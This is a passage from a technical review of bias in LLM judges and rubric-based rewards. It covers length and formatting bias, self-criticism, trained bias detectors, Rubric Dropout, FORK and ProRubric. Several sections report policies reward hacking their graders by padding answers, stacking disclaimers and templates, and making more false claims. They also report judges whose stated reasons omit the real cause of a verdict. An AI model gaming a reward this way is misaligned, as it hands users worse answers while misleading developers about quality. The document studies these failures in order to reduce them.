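3. A second pass, in which the judge considers whether the formatting influenced its verdict and then chooses again.
4. A separate critic, which is another model trained to spot biased verdicts. It writes the criticism, and the judge reads it before choosing again.

A judge can pick the wrong answer here because it doesn't know the product and falls back on formatting, or because it knows the product but still gives formatting too much weight. Reasoning can help in both cases, but a warning can help only in the second. Judges can also easily ignore a warning. In the padding tests described earlier, all five LLM judges of 2026 marked down padded answers even though CALM's prompt told them to disregard length.

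### Nine strategies on five judges

In *Judging the Judges*, the independent researcher Sadman Kabir Soumik compared nine strategies on five judges released in 2024 and 2025:

- a minimal prompt, as the baseline
- step-by-step analysis before the verdict
- scores on five criteria alongside the verdict
- two calls with the responses in opposite orders, and a tie if the verdicts disagree
- a majority vote over three calls to one judge
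- a panel of judges from different companies
- a reference answer to compare against
- a combination of analysis, criteria and swapped orders, at twice the baseline's number of calls
- a fuller and more expensive combination

The comparison mainly tests reasoning and repeated judging, because none of the methods compared warns the judge about a particular bias or has it criticize its own verdict.

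To measure bias, Soumik built pairs for which the right verdict should be a tie, then computed

bias = share of verdicts for the response with the feature − share for the other response

In the style test, the judges compared 50 responses in Markdown with the same content in plain prose, in both orders. The score is the share of pairs in which a judge picked Markdown minus the share in which it picked plain prose, so a judge that picks Markdown in 80% of pairs, plain prose in 8% and a tie in the rest scores +0.72. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 +0.68, Llama 3.3 70B +0.40 and GPT-4o +0.10.

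No judge scored above 0.04 for position bias, but the test was easy because both responses were identical and the judge only had to notice this. The score also measures only whether a judge favours one position on average. Order still changed many individual verdicts on ordinary pairs, where GPT-4o's tie rate was 4% with the minimal prompt and 21% when disagreements between the two orders counted as ties.

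Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so a tie isn't always the right target. Soumik and a volunteer judged 30 of the style pairs and chose Markdown 57% of the time, which is about +0.14 on the same scale. Four of the judges chose it in 73% to 97% of those pairs, and GPT-4o in 53%. Two annotators are too few to set a precise target, especially as they agreed on only 53% of pairs, but the two Gemini models and Claude chose Markdown much more often than they did. The preference also varied by subject, with Claude scoring +1.00 on mathematics and on factual questions but 0.00 on creative writing. Soumik suggests that the judges may be responding partly to a real benefit of structure in technical answers.

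### Why padded and truncated pairs are both needed

Soumik tested length with 50 padded pairs and 25 truncated ones. For the padded pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded responses from an average of 64 words to 178, adding elaboration but no new facts. Sixteen of its rewrites came out shorter than the originals, so the score depends on which response was actually longer. In the truncated pairs, the judge should prefer a complete answer of about 485 words to a copy cut to about 182.

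Simple rules for judging give different results on the two sets:

| Rule | Bias score on padded pairs | Accuracy on truncated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Always pick the longer response | +1 | 100% |
| Always pick the shorter response | −1 | 0% |
| Reward content and ignore filler | 0 | 100% |
| Reward content and penalize filler | Below 0 | 100% |
| Pick at random | About 0 | About 50% |

Neither set is enough alone. On the padded pairs, a judge that ignores filler looks the same as one that guesses, and a judge that dislikes filler looks the same as one that dislikes length. On the truncated pairs, a judge that scores content looks the same as one that counts words.

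All five judges picked the complete answer in at least 88% of truncated pairs. On padded pairs, Llama scored +0.44, Gemini Pro +0.40, Gemini Flash +0.24, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude −0.12. Claude's negative score is weak evidence that it dislikes padding. With 50 pairs, a judge that had no preference and never declared a tie would score between −0.28 and +0.28 about 95% of the time. Only Llama and Gemini Pro are outside that range.

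### Better agreement with people, but a stronger preference for length

Soumik also measured how often each judge agreed with human annotators on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions. The table shows this agreement, in percent, next to the bias scores on padded pairs. "Combined" is the cheaper of the two combinations.

| Judge | Length bias, minimal prompt | Analysis first | Combined | Agreement, minimal prompt | Analysis first | Combined |
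|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 58.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 63.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 65.0 | 66.0 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 65.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 |

The main analysis tested four strategies on each of the five judges, for 20 tests of agreement. Even if no strategy worked, about one in 20 tests would look significant at the usual 5% level, so Soumik applied the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. In a regression, three gains remained significant after the correction: Claude with the combination (+11.5 points), Gemini Flash with the combination (+7.5) and Claude with analysis first (+7.3). Only the first two were also significant in a simpler test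 that compares paired verdicts.

Despite these gains in agreement, analysis before the verdict made four of the five judges lean further towards padded responses, and so did the combination. Some of the better agreement may come from judges declaring ties more often. The annotators declared a tie in 24% of the comparisons, while Gemini Flash did so in 4% with the minimal prompt and 16% with the combination.

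Analysis worked better on style bias, which fell from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini Pro. The combination left Gemini Pro at 0.74 and raised Claude to 0.73. Soumik found no strategy that reduced the preference for length in every judge.

Analysis also helped on LLMBar, a benchmark in which one response follows the instruction and the other only looks appealing. Claude's accuracy rose from 74.0% to 87.0%, a gain that remained statistically significant after correction, and three other judges gained three or four points. Judging each pair again with the order swapped lowered every judge's accuracy on LLMBar, with GPT-4o falling the most, by 11 points. This happened because a pair counted as a tie when the two verdicts disagreed, and LLMBar always has a better response.

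### How the Reasoning-based Bias Detector works

Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* that many judges can't reflect well enough on their own verdicts. They therefore train a separate critic, the Reasoning-based Bias Detector, on four biases: verbosity, position, claimed majority opinion and emotional tone.

Training starts with two versions of the same questions. For verbosity, the ordinary version pairs a correct worked solution to a school mathematics problem with a wrong solution of similar length. The biased version cuts the correct solution down to its final answer, leaving 2 tokens against 139. If a judge is right on the ordinary version and wrong on the biased one, its verdict on the biased version counts as biased.

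A larger reasoning model then writes an analysis of each verdict and decides whether it was biased. The researchers keep the analysis only if the decision matches the label. They train the detector on about 1,670 of these analyses. It comes in sizes from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

In use, the judge gives a verdict and the detector reads it together with the question and both responses. If the detector finds bias, the judge reads the detector's analysis and decides again. This repeats until the detector finds no bias or the process reaches a set limit.

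On the shortened answers, the 8-billion-parameter detector raised the accuracy of eight judges by an average of 37.2 percentage points. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 71.6% to 91.2%. A warning in the prompt raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy only from 56.2% to 57.6%, while the detector raised it to 94.0%.

Part of that improvement probably has little to do with bias. Llama 3.1 8B reached 92.0% with the detector, but it had picked the correct answer only 47% of the time on the ordinary version, where both answers showed their working. Information about verbosity could hardly have taught it the mathematics. Because there are only two options, telling a judge that its verdict was biased also gives it a strong hint to pick the other one. The written analysis may also contain the solution, since the detector is a reasoning model. When GPT-4o received only the detector's yes-or-no label, its accuracy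 rose to 76.4%, far below its accuracy with the full analysis.

A detector could also succeed by always favoring the shorter answer. Yang and colleagues tested for this with a set of examples in which the longer answer was always correct. A version trained only on yes-or-no labels fell to zero accuracy, so it had learned that shortcut. The version trained to write an analysis stayed accurate, which is good evidence that training it to write explanations produced more than a preference for shorter answers.

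Gains were smaller on benchmarks the researchers hadn't built. The 8-billion-parameter detector raised average accuracy from 68.1% to 69.1% on the verbosity part of LLMBar. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs of answers on subjects such as mathematics and code, it raised accuracy from 70.5% to 72.6%. The 14-billion-parameter version reached 79.2% on LLMBar's verbosity part and 77.3% on JudgeBench.

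### Self-criticism against the trained detector

Newer judges may no longer need a separate critic. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the 8-billion-parameter detector with two methods that require no training. Bias-aware prompting names and describes the bias in the judge's prompt. Self-debiasing asks the judge to analyze its verdict for that bias and then reconsider.

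They tested three judges on the detector's four original biases and three new ones: false citations, confident wording and formatting. In the formatting test, the wrong answer has equations, step headers and labels, while the correct one is plain text. The verbosity test uses the shortened answers from Yang and colleagues. These are the accuracies for both, in percent:

| Judge | Method | Verbosity | Formatting |
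|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard prompt | 94.0 | 97.6 |
| | Warning | 95.2 | 96.8 |
| | Trained detector | 97.8 | 95.0 |
| | Self-criticism | 98.6 | 98.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Standard prompt | 95.0 | 95.2 |
| | Warning | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| | Trained detector | 97.2 | 94.0 |
| | Self-criticism | 95.8 | 97.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Standard prompt | 76.4 | 91.2 |
| | Warning | 75.4 | 90.8 |
| | Trained detector | 89.4 | 88.6 |
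| | Self-criticism | 91.6 | 95.6 |

Self-criticism beat the standard prompt in 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias. The detector helped every judge with verbosity, which it was trained on. However, it did worse than the standard prompt in five of the nine combinations involving biases outside its training, including all three for formatting. Yin and colleagues note that a detector trained on those biases would probably do better.

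Warnings lowered formatting accuracy for all three judges, but only by two to four verdicts out of 500 each, which chance could explain. Overcorrection can't explain the drops, because the plain answer is always correct in this test, so a judge that penalized formatting would score higher.

The gains from self-criticism are hard to interpret for the same reason. The correct answer in the verbosity test is also always the shorter one, so a judge could improve on both tests by switching to the shorter or plainer answer after self-criticism, without looking at content.

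In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 checked its own verdicts on the verbosity test. Its accuracy rose from 94.0% to only 94.8% when the prompt asked about "any systematic bias", to 97.8% when the prompt listed all seven biases, and to 98.6% when the prompt named verbosity bias. Naming the bias may help the judge notice a real mistake, or it may just hint at the right answer.

Warnings worked much better against false citations. Gemma's accuracy rose from 51.0% to 74.8% with a warning and to 65.6% with self-criticism. Of the 106 cases Claude initially got wrong, a warning fixed 62 and self-criticism fixed 28. During self-criticism, Claude often identified the citation as fake and the claim as false, but still judged its verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. A designer who expects a specific trick can therefore do better by warning the judge before it gives a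 verdict.

### Judges that reason first

Reasoning models write out a long train of thought before answering. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran the same small judge, Qwen3 4B, with its reasoning mode off and on. When another model padded the worse response, the judge kept its verdict 73.9% of the time without reasoning and 83.5% with it.

Much of that improvement may come from greater consistency in general. The researchers also tested the effect of adding an irrelevant sentence about an assistant volunteering at an animal shelter. On the same two categories of questions, reasoning raised consistency in that test from 84.3% to 92.8%. Padding changed about 10 more verdicts per 100 than the irrelevant sentence did without reasoning, and about 9 more with it. The comparison is rough because the padding test used only questions with checkable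 answers and padded only the worse response, as CALM's original test does.

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train a judge to reason. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) made 22,000 pairs of responses in which the better one was known in advance. For chat, a language model altered the user's request and answered the altered version, which gave a worse response to the original. For mathematics, the worse response was one with the wrong answer. The judge writes its reasoning and a verdict, and earns a reward of 1 if the verdict is correct. In one version, it earns the reward only if it is correct with the two responses shown in both orders. The judges learned to list criteria, write their own reference answer and recheck each response against it.

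On RM-Bench, this training raised average accuracy from 54.0% to 73.4% for a judge with 8 billion parameters and from 69.5% to 82.7% for one with 70 billion. General reasoning ability may account for most of the larger model's gain, since a model with the same base that was trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, but not trained as a judge, scored 80.8%.

*RM-R1* (2025), which describes another family of judges trained to reason, reports results for easy and hard comparisons separately. These are more useful than an average, which can rise without any change in reliance on style. In the table, "distilled" means the judge started from a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The two Skywork reward models, included for comparison, write no reasoning. Accuracy is in percent, and the gap between easy and hard comparisons is in percentage points.

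| Judge | Easy | Normal | Hard | Gap | Chat | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 42.4 | 69.5 | 60.6 |
| Skywork, Gemma 2 27B | 78.0 | 69.2 | 54.9 | 23.1 | 69.5 | 54.7 |
| RM-R1, 7B | 79.2 | 71.7 | 59.7 | 19.5 | 66.6 | 67.0 |
| RM-R1, 7B distilled | 75.9 | 73.1 | 68.1 | 7.8 | 64.0 | 83.9 |
| RM-R1, 32B distilled | 89.5 | 85.4 | 76.7 | 12.8 | 74.2 | 91.8 |

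The reasoning judges have smaller gaps, and the largest reasoning judge is also much more accurate when styles match. Most of its advantage comes from subjects where it can work out the answer. It beats the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model by 37 points in mathematics but by less than 5 in chat. The distilled 7-billion-parameter judge has the smallest gap in the table and the lowest chat accuracy.

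Skywork-Reward-V2, the reward model with the very large training set, writes no reasoning but scores higher than any judge in this table on easy, normal and hard comparisons.

Reasoning can also make a judge vulnerable to new surface features. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) found that inserting phrases such as "wait, let me think about it" between two answers made reasoning judges more likely to choose the later one. A policy trained against such a judge could learn to imitate reflection instead of adding lists. On one set of human preferences, falsely telling DeepSeek-R1 that most people favored the wrong answer cut its accuracy from 73% to 37%. Reasoning judges were more robust than ordinary ones on factual questions. Zhou and colleagues also found that strong judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were still susceptible to several biases.

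A judge's explanation may leave out the actual cause of its verdict, so a designer can't rely on it to see whether style had an effect. *The Silent Judge* (2025) calls these omitted causes "unacknowledged" shortcuts and measures how often judges mention irrelevant labels that shift their verdicts. On a set of creative writing, GPT-4o's verdicts shifted by 16 points in favor of responses labeled as new over those labeled as old.

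Rewarding a judge's rationale as well as its verdict during training might help. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) does this by having a second language model check the rationale, and reports gains of more than 7% on JudgeBench. Rewarding the rationale alone failed, because the judge began giving verdicts that contradicted it.

### Questions with one correct answer

Most of these tests use questions with a single correct answer, on topics such as school mathematics or common misconceptions. These questions are easy to score, but they also favor the methods being tested, because a judge that can solve the problem doesn't have to rely on length or formatting. Extra reasoning gives the judge more chances to find the solution.

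There is no equivalent calculation for a letter of condolence or a travel plan. The judge has to decide how much detail the reader wants and whether headings help, and more reasoning may just produce more arguments for the longer response. Soumik's results are consistent with this, since most judges favored padding more when they analyzed the responses before giving a verdict. His padded pairs include creative writing and factual questions, and he suggests that the more elaborate prompts lead judges to regard the longer answer as more thorough. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not apply to subjective tasks.

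### The cost of extra passes

A warning adds a sentence or two to the prompt. The other methods cost more, which matters when a judge has to score every response in a training run:

| Method | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Reasoning first, Qwen3 4B | About 1.5 to 2.5 times the computation |
| Both orders | Twice the calls |
| Self-criticism | An analysis and a new verdict after the first one |
| Trained detector | About 470 tokens and 1.5 seconds per verdict, plus a new verdict when it finds bias |

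At Soumik's prices for the cheaper combination, 80,000 comparisons would cost about $80 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $1,200 with Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini Flash also agreed with people slightly more often, so paying for the stronger judge would have been a poor choice here. Returns from repeated reasoning can also diminish quickly. Having J1 reason about each pair 32 times and take the majority verdict improved its accuracy by at most 1.5 points on a benchmark of human preferences and checkable answers.

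Designers could save money by running the extra passes only on pairs where one response is much longer. In the comparison by Mikhailov and colleagues, judges favored longer responses more than people did mainly when the longer response was at least twice the length of the other. But a length filter would miss pairs that differ only in formatting, where Soumik's judges showed their strongest bias.

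## Judging by separate criteria, and why rubrics can still reward length

When a request has no single correct answer, a judge can use a rubric to check whether a response contains particular things, one criterion at a time. Headings are less likely to sway a judge asked "Does the response say when to call a doctor?" than one asked "Which response is better?"

Malaquias Jr. et al. (2026), in *Prosa*, argue that a single overall score forces a judge to combine many qualities into one number, which takes a strong judge and obscures the reasons for the score. A pass-or-fail verdict on one criterion is simpler. Exam grading results in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) support this. Small judges with a rubric gave the same scores as the most expensive ones and showed none of the length bias known from pairwise comparisons. Without the rubric, scores rose and the judges agreed less.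 However, nearly all of the rubric's benefit came from the official answer it contained, which a rubric for a travel plan request would not have.

A judge can grade the criteria one at a time or all together. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) mainly grades them one at a time to avoid halo effects, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the scores on others.

However, judges that use a rubric tend to overlook whatever it leaves out, which *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) calls "criteria loophole bias". According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), rubrics make judges more accurate on ordinary samples but less accurate on adversarial ones. The lower accuracy on adversarial samples is a concern for training, because training pushes a policy towards whatever the judge overrates.

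### The score as a share of criteria met

The usual rubric score is the weighted share of criteria that a response meets:

score = Σ wₖ · gₖ / Σ wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the judge finds that the response meets it and 0 otherwise. (Some rubrics also give negative weights to faults, and a response then earns the weight by avoiding the fault.)

Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt, and a judge grades two responses:

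| Criterion | Weight | Response of 60 words | Response of 400 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to blot the stain, not rub it | 3 | Met | Met |
| Explains why to avoid hot water | 2 | Met | Met |
| Lists at least three treatments | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Suggests testing on a hidden spot | 1 | Not met | Met |
| Sets out numbered steps | 1 | Not met | Met |
| Makes no false claims | 1 | Met | Not met |
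| **Score** | | **0.6** | **0.9** |

The first five are presence criteria, which a response meets by including something, and the last is an absence criterion, which it meets by avoiding something. The longer response gains 0.4 for its additions and loses only 0.1 for a false claim. Further false claims would not lower its score, because it has already failed that criterion. The rubric also deducts nothing for the extra 340 words.

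A policy can therefore gain by guessing. If an extra claim has a 30% chance of earning 1 point by meeting a criterion and a 20% chance of losing 1 point as the first false claim, adding it gains 0.1 points on average.

### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar imbalance in RubricHub, a widely used collection of rubrics. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria by what the judge has to check. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%. Almost half the total weight was on specific statements a response should make, and 17.9% was on lists such as "at least three symptoms". Another 11.3% was on style and communication, so a rubric can also reward formatting directly.

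They then trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical questions, with gpt-oss-120b grading its responses against these rubrics. Average response length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The share of presence criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, probably because a policy can add the same disclaimer to almost any medical answer.

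GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compared the trained model with the original. They chose the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but chose the original on 78.4% without it. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

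The prompt without the rubric favored shorter responses. It included conciseness among its five criteria and told the judges that a long list with several errors should score lower than a shorter, fully accurate response. These instructions may explain some of the preference for the original model, especially since judges of this generation already tend to penalize padding. The loss of factual correctness is harder to explain this way, though language models, not doctors, judged that too.

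When Mahmoud and colleagues followed the same prompts through training, the share of presence criteria met had a correlation of 0.53 with response length, while the correlation for absence criteria was about zero. But many things change together during training, and Mahmoud and colleagues say they have not established a cause. Meeting more presence criteria also went with more false claims, but not with a higher proportion of false claims. Longer responses apparently contained more errors because they made more claims.

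The rubric grader's mistakes add to the problem. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini as grader, the panel of three judges unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria it newly credited early in training and 65% later. With the stronger gpt-oss-120b, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was to credit a two-part criterion when the response met only one part. Responses grew to 4.1 times their original length with the weaker grader and 2.8 times with the stronger one, so better grading reduced the growth but didn't stop it.

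### Rubric Dropout: scoring on a random part of the rubric

A fixed rubric rewards the same trick at every training step. If a tidy bulleted summary always satisfies "well organized", the policy learns to put one in every answer. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step. All 16 responses to a prompt are still comparable because they share the same remaining criteria. The method needs no extra judge calls.

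They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the policies every 20 steps on other benchmarks. In the medical run without dropout, the stronger judge's score peaked at around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising. These are the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model, in percent:

| Domain | Criteria dropped | Best score | Average, steps 400–600 |
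|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| | About half | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| | About half | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mostly slows the decline later in training. A developer who stopped training at the best point would gain only 0.3 points from dropout in medicine and 2.3 in science, but the training judge's score keeps rising, so the developer can't use it to find that point. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than dropping none.

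Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, and dropping one leaves the other. If each of two copies has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear only 25% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout, which removes similar criteria together, further improved the stronger judge's scores in both domains and at every model size.

Dropout can't correct the imbalance between presence and absence criteria, however. If presence criteria carry 90% of a rubric's weight, they will also carry about 90% of the weight in a random half of it, on average. Yang and colleagues show that, before the rewards for a prompt are standardized, dropout only rescales the average training signal and adds noise. The noise is greatest for responses whose advantage depends on a single criterion, which may be why dropout works against templates. Late in the science run without dropout, every response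 reached the length limit, and most of the text was repeated headers and placeholder lists. Policies trained with dropout kept more variety in their output.

The stronger judge also graded with rubrics. Its scores can reveal a policy that fools a weak grader, but they are less useful for detecting one that meets the criteria and still writes worse answers.

### FORK: making every sentence count

The rubric score measures what information retrieval calls recall, the share of the wanted content that a response includes. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, add precision, the share of the response that is worth including. Their reward, FORK, works in five steps:

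1. A language model splits the response into units of about one sentence.
2. For each criterion the response meets, the model finds the units that help to meet it. The criterion has one credit, which those units share equally.
3. The model sets a threshold, and units with enough credit count as necessary.
4. It separately checks whether each unit is factually correct.
5. Precision is the share of units that are both necessary and correct.

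Repetition therefore lowers precision. If three sentences make the same point, each gets only a third of the credit. The final reward combines precision P with recall R:

reward = (1 + β²) · P · R / (β² · P + R)

With β = 1, this is the ordinary harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low. In the wine example, suppose that 4 of the short response's 5 sentences are necessary and correct, as are 9 of the long response's 30 sentences. The short response then has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.6, which gives a reward of 0.69. The long response has a precision of 0.3 and a recall of 0.9, which gives a reward of 0.45. The short response now gets the higher reward.

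The results below are for Qwen2.5 7B on medical questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-5.4, without a rubric, judged the trained model better than the untrained one. All figures except length are percentages.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 |
| Rubric score | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1 | 9,195 |
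| Rubric score with two general criteria added | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3 | 8,457 |
| Preference for the whole response | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4 | 3,584 |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0 | 3,533 |

FORK keeps most of the gain in recall with responses less than half as long. The two general criteria require every part of a response to be necessary and every claim to be correct, which FORK measures sentence by sentence. The criteria had little effect when they were added as two more items in a long list.

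GPT-5.4 judged the responses with Mahmoud and colleagues' prompt, which rewards conciseness, so FORK's short responses had an advantage. With a different prompt, FORK's win rate was even higher, at 84.8%. FORK's policy scored about the same as the untrained model for factual correctness (4.81 against 4.90 out of 7) and higher for completeness (5.73 against 4.83), which is better than brevity alone would achieve.

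How the reward combines precision and recall matters as much as including precision. When Ryu and colleagues used a simple average instead of the harmonic mean, the policy's recall fell to 26.2%, and higher precision made up for the loss. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which rewarding well-supported claims led a model to make only high-confidence claims and its responses became much shorter.

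FORK also depends heavily on the rubric being complete. If no criterion in the wine example mentions dried stains, FORK penalizes a useful sentence about them as unnecessary, whereas an ordinary rubric score would ignore it. Necessity is also harder for the grader to judge than factual correctness. Its verdicts had a correlation with those of stronger models of 0.53 for necessity and 0.70 for correctness. Still, removing the 40% of sentences that FORK's method rated least necessary from a set of responses hardly lowered their recall.

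### ProRubric: criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) places more of the blame on adding up the criteria than on the criteria themselves. In a sum, a response can make up for missing the most important advice by including several less important items. The paper's method, ProRubric, sorts a medical checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. A group counts only if the response meets all of its criteria and doesn't trigger a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care:

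score = Σ W_d · (product of the gₖ in group d) / Σ W_d

where W_d is the total weight of group d.

In one example, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The original rubric has 32 criteria worth 233 points. ProRubric sorts them into recognizing an emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). A language model rewrites each group as a paragraph, and the judge gives one verdict on each. A response that fails a 10-point criterion would lose 4% of the score in a plain sum, but if that criterion belongs to the emergency group, the response loses all 59 points, or 25%.

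The researchers trained Qwen3 4B and tested it on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that played no part in training, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both, on a scale where 100 is perfect:

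| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| The same, with half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Same criteria, grouped but not reworded | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

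Grouping the same criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so summing the criteria was part of the problem. But giving the judge the whole list and asking for one score from 1 to 10 worked as well as ProRubric. This casts doubt on the original hope behind rubrics, since that method gives up separate verdicts. In science, however, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness, while the methods that kept the original criteria recovered at most 3.2.

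ProRubric remains well below the untrained model on appropriateness. It still adds the groups' scores together, so a policy can earn more reward by covering another group. Its responses are still more than three times as long as before training.

### Whether length is the cause or a symptom

To test whether length explains the failure, the researchers halved the maximum response from 8,192 tokens to 4,096 and trained again on the sum of criteria (the half-limit row in the table). Responses became 42% shorter, but appropriateness rose by only 1.1 points, which is within the variation between training runs. They conclude that length is "the vehicle, not the cause".

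The test is good evidence that lowering the length limit doesn't repair the policy, but weaker evidence that length does no harm. The shorter responses still had more than twice as many characters as the untrained model's, so they may have been long enough to make the main advice hard to find. The reward was also unchanged, so training still encouraged the policy to fill the smaller space with the same kind of material.

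In a more direct test of the reward, the researchers edited the untrained model's medical answers and measured how the rubric score changed on a scale of 0 to 100. Naming an extra item without discussing it added 7.3 points, and adding relevant material not covered by any criterion added 22.7. Deleting the key advice lowered the score by only 0.9. Because the edits were deliberate, they show that the summed score itself rewards additions, which Mahmoud and colleagues' correlations could not show. ProRubric reduced the gain from naming an extra item to 2.2 points.

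One comparison also suggests that content matters separately from length. When both policies had a limit of 2,048 tokens, a judge without a rubric preferred ProRubric's medical answers to those of the policy trained on the sum in 83% of pairs with a clear winner.

Length itself can still make a response worse. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the policy trained on the sum wrote 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that a referral to emergency care not be so wordy that it distracts the user. ProRubric's policy met both in 5,277 characters. In creative and practical writing, though, appropriateness rose by 16.0 points after training on the same kind of summed reward, and the researchers don't know why.

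If length is mainly a symptom, changing what is rewarded should help more than limiting length. The researchers tried adding one criterion to every rubric, that the response should answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user. With the ordinary sum, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, although responses became only 9% shorter. The physicians' criteria cover nearly the same thing, so some of this gain comes from training on the standard used in the test.

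Ryu and colleagues' two general criteria helped much less, perhaps because they were weighted differently. In the ProRubric experiment, the added criterion carried between a sixth and a third of the total weight, so a policy could not easily make up for failing it by adding a few extra facts.

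## What happens when a model is trained against a corrected judge

A benchmark such as RM-Bench tests a judge on fixed responses, but during training the policy adapts its responses to the judge. A corrected judge can therefore pass the benchmark and still cause problems in training, for two reasons.

Features correlate differently in different collections of text. Suppose long and short responses in a benchmark contain hedges equally often. Removing a judge's bonus for length then appears to change only how it scores length. But the policy may cut hedges first when it shortens its own responses, in which case the same correction also makes the policy sound more certain.

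The other reason is that training depends on the size of the score differences, while ranking accuracy depends only on which score is higher. Doubling every score leaves ranking accuracy unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. In the Skywork example from the first section, a policy that structured half of its responses moved to 65.5% with β = 1, and would move to 78% with the scores doubled. A correction that subtracts a length term usually changes the spread of the scores too. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy.

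### The possible outcomes of a repair

To classify what a repair does, Lamparth and colleagues compare two policies with the same starting point and the same β. One trains on the original judge and the other on the repaired judge. They then ask whether true quality went up or down, and whether any spurious feature changed other than the one the repair targeted:

| True quality | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
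|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Bias substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution (harmful) |

They use "bias substitution" to mean a repair that reduces a policy's exploitation of one feature but shifts it onto another. Here, "overcorrection" describes the resulting policy, whereas earlier sections used it for a judge that penalizes a feature it used to reward.

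A developer can find the cause of an overcorrection by applying only part of the correction. If half the correction gives a better policy than no correction, the full correction was too strong. If the correction makes the policy worse at every strength, it probably has a misspecified target, as described earlier.

### Why a fixed test set isn't enough

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed test set can always distinguish between success, bias substitution and overcorrection, even if the test set includes the true quality of every response.

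Their proof uses a toy model in which each response has three numbers, which we can think of as length, confidence and content. True quality is content alone. The original judge's score is the sum of all three, and the repair subtracts length from that sum. In the test set, the three numbers are unrelated.

The policies differ from the test set, and from each other, in how length goes together with the other two numbers in their own writing. Rewarding length also increases whatever tends to accompany it, and removing the reward undoes that increase. When each number has a variance of 1, the repair has these effects:

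change in confidence = −(correlation of length and confidence) / β

change in content = −(correlation of length and content) / β

With β = 1, four starting policies give four outcomes:

| Length and confidence | Length and content | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
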